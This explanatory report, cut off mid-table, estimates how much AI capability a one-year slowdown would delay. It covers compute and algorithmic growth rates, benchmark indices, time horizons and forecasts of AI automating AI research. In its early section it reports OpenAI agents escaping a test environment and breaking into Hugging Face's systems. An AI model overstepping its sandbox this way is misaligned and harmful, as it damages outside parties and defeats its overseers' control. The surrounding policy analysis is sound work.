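# How much AI capability a one-year slowdown would hold back

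## What a one-year slowdown can delay, and how the lag is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A slowdown is any measure, voluntary or legal, that makes the next models arrive later than they otherwise would. A "one-year slowdown" could mean a year's delay to the product the public can buy, to the tool a company's own researchers use, or to the research behind the next model. These delays hold back very different amounts of capability.

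### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through the usual stages, starting with training. In training, the developer runs a program on a very large number of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) at a site in Texas, in its largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

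The next stage is internal use, in which a developer's own staff use a model, including for AI research, before or without its public release. Staff at OpenAI had Astra weeks before the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company restricted deployment at first, then made the model more widely available internally as a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software with little supervision). Outsiders see little of this stage, but it matters a great deal here because a model that can write code and run experiments can help build its successor.

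On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days". The second step is public release, which means making a model available to the general public rather than to a few selected partners. Astra went from partners to the public quickly, whereas Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a very restricted set of partners in April 2026, as Willison reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026).

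OpenAI delayed Astra at more than one of these points. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August.

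OpenAI also delayed some internal use of Astra. In early August, its tests left open whether the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards.

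These delays lasted weeks. If each lasted a year, their effects would differ. A hold on public release alone would make customers wait, but the developer could continue its research by training new models and using them internally. A hold on internal use would prevent researchers from using the newest model, though they could still work by themselves or with older models. If the developer stopped large training runs, every later model would be delayed, but its staff could still look for better algorithms and test them in small experiments. (OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold.) A full halt to research would stop that work too, but data centre construction might continue, in which case the developer would have more chips when it resumed than when it stopped.

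### Two ways to state a delay

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual unit is the operation, one basic step of arithmetic. Two developers with equal compute can get different results if one has better algorithms. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer has four times the hardware it had a year ago, and its new methods reach the same result with a third of the operations, its effective compute has risen twelvefold.

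Some of the gain now comes from AI itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. A weak form of this already exists. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, so this figure doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole is going.

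The effect of a slowdown can be stated as a time lag or a capability gap. The time lag is how many months later a given capability arrives than it would have without the slowdown. The capability gap is how much less capable the delayed system is on a given date. The gap means very little without a stated scale, which could be effective compute, an index that combines many tests into one score, or a list of milestones.

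Both quantities compare the world with a slowdown to a world without one, which has to be modeled because nobody can observe it. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best model the public can use. It is easier to check because an auditor with access to both models could measure it.

The time lag and the capability gap are easy to confuse because, on a steady curve, a given lag always corresponds to the same gap. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year (a round number, used only to simplify the arithmetic). If the leading model starts at 1, it has effective compute of 10^t after t years, and a model exactly 12 months behind has 10^(t − 1). The leading model always has ten times as much effective compute, a gap of one order of magnitude.

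In a scenario where growth accelerates, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. After t years, the leader has 10^(t(t + 1)/2) times its starting effective compute and 10^t times that of a model 12 months behind. The time lag is 12 months in every row of this table.

| Years from start | Steady growth: leader | Steady growth: 12 months behind | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader | Accelerating growth: 12 months behind | Ratio |
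|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 billion | 1 million | 10,000 |

The gap is constant only on a log scale. Even on the steady curve, the absolute difference grows from 9 units after one year to 9,000 after four. Logs are the usual choice because models tend to improve by roughly similar amounts each time their developers multiply compute by the same factor.

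A fixed capability gap can also be converted into a time lag. If a regulator let the public have models one factor of ten behind the leader, then on the accelerating curve the public would be 12 months behind at the end of the first year and under three months behind at the end of the fourth.

An example closer to the real debate uses two milestones from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI development. The first, Automated Coder, is AI that fully automates software engineering. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For illustration, the group puts 18 months between the two at full speed, though it is highly uncertain how fast this takeoff period would really go. In this scenario, on the day the leader reaches top-expert-dominating AI, a developer 12 months behind would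 be only six months past Automated Coder. That developer would be a third of the way from the first milestone to the second in time, and perhaps less in capability if progress speeds up along the way.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Warnings about AI safety had circulated for a decade before AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July, and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, followed a week later.

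The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

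*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports Andrew Trask's count of signatories on the day the letter was published, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. More people signed afterwards, and Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks.

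By September some of them were going further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Amodei also published an essay in favour of slowing down.

### Pausing, pacing and the case against both

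The July letter's signatories want the means to slow AI development later, but the letter doesn't call for a slowdown now. Many of them distinguish pausing, which means not developing more capable models for a time, from pacing, which means keeping development below some speed. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, likened pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Mowshowitz quoted the comparison in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, next to a remark by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. When Ball signed the letter, he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

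Micah Carroll of OpenAI, another signatory, is less relaxed. He wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, may soon be urgent. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause development immediately.

A pause and a slower pace can both delay the same capability by a year. In the 18-month scenario, a 12-month pause at Automated Coder moves top-expert-dominating AI from month 18 to month 30, provided nothing builds up during the pause that speeds the work afterwards. Making every step take two-thirds longer also moves it to month 30, without stopping work. But for the capability originally reached in month 9, the lag is 12 months under the pause and only six under the slower pace, so anyone who quotes a lag needs to name the capability at which they measured it.

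The most prominent reason opponents give for rejecting a slowdown is China. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. If Bessent is right, a slowdown in the United States would delay American models while the world's frontier kept moving. China has called the push for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios put the share of the stock market that depends on the AI story at roughly 40%.

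Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different argument on the day the letter came out. According to Axios's *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he said broad access to what he calls "personal superintelligence" would guard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. This is a much stronger argument against delaying public release, which leaves the best models with the companies that made them, than against halting training, which also holds back those companies' own models.

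Some critics suspect the signatories of advertising their products or of seeking rules that would protect the big companies. Robert O'Callahan, a software developer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. These questions about who should control a slowdown are serious, but they don't affect how much capability a one-year slowdown would hold back.

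Mowshowitz thinks most of the sincere disagreement comes down to forecasts. People who expect AI to keep improving at about the present rate think a year's delay would do little except postpone better medicine and software, while those who expect AI to take over AI research soon think the delay would come when AI is improving fastest.

### The order of the estimate

An estimate of what the year holds back has to settle these points, and the order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

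1. Which stage the slowdown delays. A hold on public release leaves research running, and a halt to training does not.
2. Which growth rates apply. Physical compute and algorithms improve at separate rates, and the two together turn 12 months into a factor of effective compute.
3. How strong the feedback is. The more AI systems speed up AI research, the more capability a 12-month lag contains.
4. Whether compute keeps growing during the delay. If it does, a developer can make up part of the lost time afterwards.
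5. Who else keeps going. A developer that stays outside the slowdown limits how far the frontier as a whole falls behind.

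## Choosing growth rates and converting a year at a steady pace

If growth is steady, a developer that loses a year loses one year's growth in effective compute. Published growth rates for physical compute alone range from 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

### Which growth rate for compute

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, costs and performance. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, or doubles every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, led by sales of Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find the change statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

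Quarterly sales measure how much compute the world adds, but developers train and run models on the stock, which is everything installed so far. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and chipmakers sell another 160 during the year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock grows 2.6-fold, to 260. If sales rise 2.5-fold to 400 the next year, the stock reaches 660, again about 2.5 times what it was. If sales stay at 160 instead, the stock still grows 1.6-fold, to 420. A rule that held chip sales at today's level would therefore slow the growth of compute but not stop it.

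Total capacity also responds late to changes in sales growth. It had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an older figure from Epoch AI, but that period includes the 2023 surge. In the year to mid-2026 it grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The capacity to run AI agents on those chips rose 4.6-fold over the same year. To produce each small piece of an agent's text, the chips have to fetch the model's numbers from memory, so fast memory and fast links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that takes memory and links into account, and newer chips do much better on it. The 4.6-fold figure is the right one for estimating how many copies of a model could work at once, but it doesn't show how large a model a developer could train.

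The best record of a single developer's compute is OpenAI's, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these disclosures into the equivalent number of H100 chips: 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, or about fourfold a year. Power tripled each year, and the rest of the growth came from chips that do more work per watt. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, and the rest served users. The research share was higher in 2024, so the compute available for research grew more slowly than the total.

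According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These rates are easy to mistake for growth in compute itself, which can be faster because a dollar spent on new chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

A developer can outgrow the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it. If OpenAI grows fourfold a year while the stock grows 2.6-fold, its share rises by about half each year, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI concludes that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for the scaling to continue. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

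The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fastest, at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Developers achieved this by using more chips, using better chips and training for longer. But a training run uses part of a developer's total compute, so it can't keep growing faster than the total forever. If a run uses a tenth of the total and grows fivefold a year while the total grows fourfold, it will use the whole total in about ten years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, that happens in a little over three. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year and also slower than training runs have grown.

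| Quantity | Growth per year | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | How fast the world adds hardware |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | How much hardware exists |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | How many copies of a model can work at once |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | How much compute one site can offer |
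| OpenAI's total compute | 4-fold | What one leading developer has for research, training and customers |
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | How much compute goes into the next model |

A slowdown acts on developers, so a fourfold growth rate is a reasonable main case for an illustrative scenario. A 2.5-fold rate suits a developer that can no longer increase its share of the world's chips.

### Why lead times could slow the growth of compute

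All of these rates describe the recent past. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that developers are unlikely to sustain them. Lead time is the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Hardware used to add almost nothing to lead times because developers could rent the chips they needed within days. Larger projects need new buildings, then power plants, and eventually new chip factories.

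| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 |

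Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The delays compound because investors don't know what a thousandfold increase would earn, so they will probably fund a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before funding the next. Longer lead times mean fewer rounds of investment in a decade. In 2025 OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to push it to around 2035.

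The argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. Elsewhere, the same article gives eight months, not a year, for each tenfold increase, and four months as a plausible figure. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might learn to judge returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for a product.

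The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI now puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, close to what the table implies. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Lead times also affect a developer's total compute more than its largest training run, which could keep growing fivefold annually for a year or two if the developer moved compute from other work.

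If growth does slow, a year's delay will hold back less effective compute than it would today.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. They inferred this from time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

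From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute, with the algorithms unchanged, raises the time horizon about 2.8-fold. At that rate, a 3.3-fold rise requires about 14 times the effective compute. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, better algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

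The uncertainty is very large, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year and an exchange rate based on only two families of models. The central figure agrees with older work. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives progress in language models as equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, which is 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from benchmark scores and also got results consistent with earlier studies. These estimates cover models up to 2025, and progress may be faster now. METR estimates that benchmark progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, for uncertain reasons, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

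People sometimes use a much higher figure in this calculation by mistake. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running an already trained model. It falls when developers make smaller models that imitate larger ones, chips get cheaper, serving software improves, or competition cuts margins. None of these necessarily lets a developer train a better frontier model with the same compute.

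The fall in cost also depends heavily on the score. Epoch AI has found annual falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold for different milestones. Part of the fall comes from hardware, so multiplying fourfold growth in compute by 13 to get 52-fold counts the improvement in chips twice, once in the compute and again in the price.

### Converting 12 months into effective compute

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 4 × 3.5 = 14-fold a year. That is about 1.15 orders of magnitude a year (0.60 from compute plus 0.54 from algorithmic efficiency), or about 25% a month. If compute instead grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 8.75-fold, or 0.94 orders of magnitude.

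| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 8.75-fold | 0.94 |
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 1.15 |
| 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 1.24 |
| 4-fold | 2-fold (low end of the 95% interval) | 8-fold | 0.90 |
| 4-fold | 37-fold (high end) | 148-fold | 2.17 |

Choosing 2.5-fold or fivefold growth in compute changes the answer by only a factor of two, while the interval for algorithmic progress changes it by a factor of almost 20. A better estimate of algorithmic progress would therefore help far more than more precise data on chip sales.

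The illustrative scenario has 18 months between Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. If effective compute grew at a steady 14-fold per year, it would increase 52-fold over that period. A developer 12 months behind would have achieved only a 3.7-fold increase by then. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which would widen the gap.

### A year on the Epoch Capabilities Index

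Effective compute measures what goes into a model. To describe what the model can do, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the approach developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The index gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

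expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with every other model's position relative to those two.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a year's delay amounts to about 14 points at the current pace. The leading models of June 2025 and June 2026 were a similar distance apart, at 15 points. OpenAI's o3-pro led in 2025 with 147.5 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in 2026 with 162.5.

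The effect of a 14-point difference depends on the task. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with that capability should score 50% on each. A model 14 points higher should score about 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

The time it takes to gain a given number of points varies. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a 14-point gap takes 28 months to close. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used data going back to 2021 and split it at April 2024, found gains of about 8 points a year before the split and 15 after. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute changed too. Dividing 14 points by 1.15 orders of magnitude gives 12 points per tenfold increase,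 but that figure is not a constant.

A year of progress is also not much larger than the uncertainty in predicting a new leading model's score. For 3 December 2026, the trend line is at 168.8 points, and the 90% prediction interval for a new leading model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. That interval is almost ten points wide, equal to about eight months of progress.

The index becomes unreliable when its benchmarks are too easy, because large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score near the top of a benchmark. It therefore needs harder tests as models improve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The index's zero point is also arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

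### A year in time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, which is human working time. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that humans have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling every four months.

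Over 12 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 at the long-run rate and 8 at the recent rate. If the leading model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a model a year behind can do tasks of about four and a half hours at the long-run rate, or two hours at the recent one.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, so a year of eightfold growth would become 6.6-fold or tenfold at the extremes. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring, because estimates of a slowdown depend more on the doubling time than on the horizons. One untested problem is that the doubling time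 could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks.

Equal multiples don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty did rise almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the problem mostly affects comparisons with older models.

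The measure becomes very imprecise once models can do nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that its expanded task set was almost saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range is nearly four doublings, which take 15 months at the recent pace, so it can hide the whole effect of a one-year slowdown.

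METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models were weaker on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This matters because choosing what to test is a large part of AI research.

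Horizons on real work also seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, a year's delay holds back practical ability by less than the eightfold figure.

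### When compute slows, algorithms slow too

The conversion above multiplies two growth rates as if they were independent. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill and colleagues modeled this link to study how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

In their model the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

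Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute spent on experiments, E:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, that ratio settles at a constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithms is therefore λ/β times that of experimental compute.

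If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both parts of effective compute now follow the same growth rate:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ, the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute, is 0.454. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ stayed constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay constant. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth.

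By this reasoning, many simple forecasts contain a double-counting error. A forecaster who lowers compute growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold but keeps algorithmic growth at 3.5-fold still counts discoveries that would have required the missing chips. If 3.5-fold algorithmic growth goes with fourfold compute growth, λ/β is about 0.90, close to the 0.95 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI in separate work. At that ratio, 2.5-fold compute growth supports only 2.3-fold algorithmic growth, so effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year instead of 8.75-fold.

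| Compute growth per year | Effective compute, algorithms fixed at 3.5-fold | Lag after one year | Effective compute, algorithms tied to compute | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 14-fold | 0 | 14-fold | 0 |
| 2.5-fold | 8.75-fold | 2 months | 5.7-fold | 4 months |
| 2-fold | 7-fold | 3 months | 3.7-fold | 6 months |
| No growth | 3.5-fold | 6 months | No growth | 12 months |

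Each lag is relative to 14-fold growth. In every row where compute slows, the forecaster who treats algorithms as independent of compute finds only about half the delay.

The right-hand columns show where the model eventually settles, which a developer wouldn't reach on the first day. It could keep running experiments on its existing chips, so algorithmic progress would slow gradually. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is months while compute is growing fast, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. Over a single year, the true lag should fall between the two columns, and the last row is the least realistic.

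### How well the compute model holds up

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

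The line flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use compute on a large model. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fitted slightly better still, at 97%. The authors rightly don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families, they inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally would.

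For their forecast they used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that can do one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone is delayed by seven years. The milestone for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years, because models get most of the way to it before the slowdown starts.

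These calendar dates are already doubtful, because the forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time and recent progress has been faster. The forecast is more useful for showing that harder milestones are delayed longer, since more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. With diminishing returns to compute, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The same proportionality applies to slowing the pace instead of pausing. If a measure halves the growth rate of research compute and algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, developers take two years to make one year's progress and end up 12 months behind.

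Epoch AI estimates that time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. ECI progress also roughly doubled in pace, and the growth of training compute did not rise to match. This fits poorly with the assumption that capability progress is strictly proportional to compute growth. Reasoning models were a change in method that a forecast based on compute alone would have missed. Proportionality may still hold in the long run, but a single discovery can easily outweigh a few months of slower chip growth.

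A larger objection is that the main model leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version that includes human researchers as well as compute, using figures for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown about 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so accounting for human hiring makes little difference.

AI systems that do research could make much more difference, because a developer can add copies of them far faster than it can hire people. The model treats experiments as the only bottleneck, which rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that its results hold only until such an explosion begins. If AI labour can substitute for experiments, a limit on chips would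 slow progress less than the model predicts. A year's halt to research would hold back more than the 14-fold gain from a year at a steady pace.

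## Adding the speed-up from AI doing AI research

The faster AI systems could do AI research themselves, the more progress a one-year slowdown would hold back. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate with host Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a median guess of four or five years of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. If each year of progress multiplies effective compute by 14, four years multiply it by about 38,000 and five years by about 540,000. A developer that lost that first year would fall behind by that factor.

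### Four or five years of progress in one

Greenblatt's estimate is for a period that hasn't started. He expects full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031.

Greenblatt first argues that developers can build small research tasks that a computer can grade, such as training a model the size of GPT-2 (from 2019) on a handful of GPUs, and use reinforcement learning to make an AI better at them. Partial success is easy to see in this kind of work. A researcher trying to make a training run twice as fast can tell when she is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close she is to a proof. Improvements also tend to stack, because most don't interfere with each other. Greenblatt expects skill at the small tasks to carry over fairly well to frontier research.

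Compute can't grow by several years' worth in one year, so most of the speed-up would have to come from better algorithms. To test whether it could, Greenblatt considers GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Anthropic's Mythos used a little over a thousand times as many. He thinks today's methods, limited to GPT-3's compute, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. From this, he very roughly equates five years of overall progress with eight years of algorithmic progress.

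The task looks harder at the growth rates in the running example. Developers gain 1.15 orders of magnitude each year, of which algorithms supply 0.54, so making five years of progress on fixed compute would take about ten and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress.

Patel doubts that AI could do this without much more data from human experts. Companies pay experts billions of dollars to write worked examples and build training tasks, and he thinks much of the improvement in coding came from that work. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. He thinks training tasks improved mainly because developers learned which ones to build, and that AI systems now do much of the building. Patel answered that data could still be essential, just as the economy would stop without oil even though oil is only about 1.5% of GDP.

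Patel's answer counters the spending argument, since a cheap input can still be essential. It doesn't address Greenblatt's narrower claim that removing the last two doublings of expert data would have made little difference. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that could help settle this. They are training models on 2026 data using the methods of each year since 2019, and training models on each year's data using today's methods.

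Patel also questions whether talent is the main constraint, since many researchers were trying to get models to reason in 2022 but the methods only worked once far more compute was available. Greenblatt accepts that plentiful compute covers up bugs and badly chosen settings, but he thinks the researchers would still have gone faster if they could have run every experiment without bugs as soon as they thought of it. He thinks the hardest work to automate is deciding what to include in very large experiments, because a developer gets only a few tries at them.

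Patel, who had long been sceptical, wrote afterwards that Greenblatt made "a pretty good case" that a speed-up of this size is plausible. The estimate is still one expert's guess about something nobody has observed.

### When a delayed year still beats the steady trend

Suppose a slowdown stops all progress for a year, after which AI takes over the research and progress runs at s times its present speed. Two years after the slowdown begins, the developer has made as much progress as s years at the present speed would bring. On the steady trend it would have made two years of progress, so it is ahead of that trend if s is greater than 2. More generally, it catches up with the steady trend s/(s − 1) years after the slowdown begins.

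| Speed after the delay (s) | Years of progress in two years, with the delay | Same speed from the start, no delay | Delayed path catches the steady trend |
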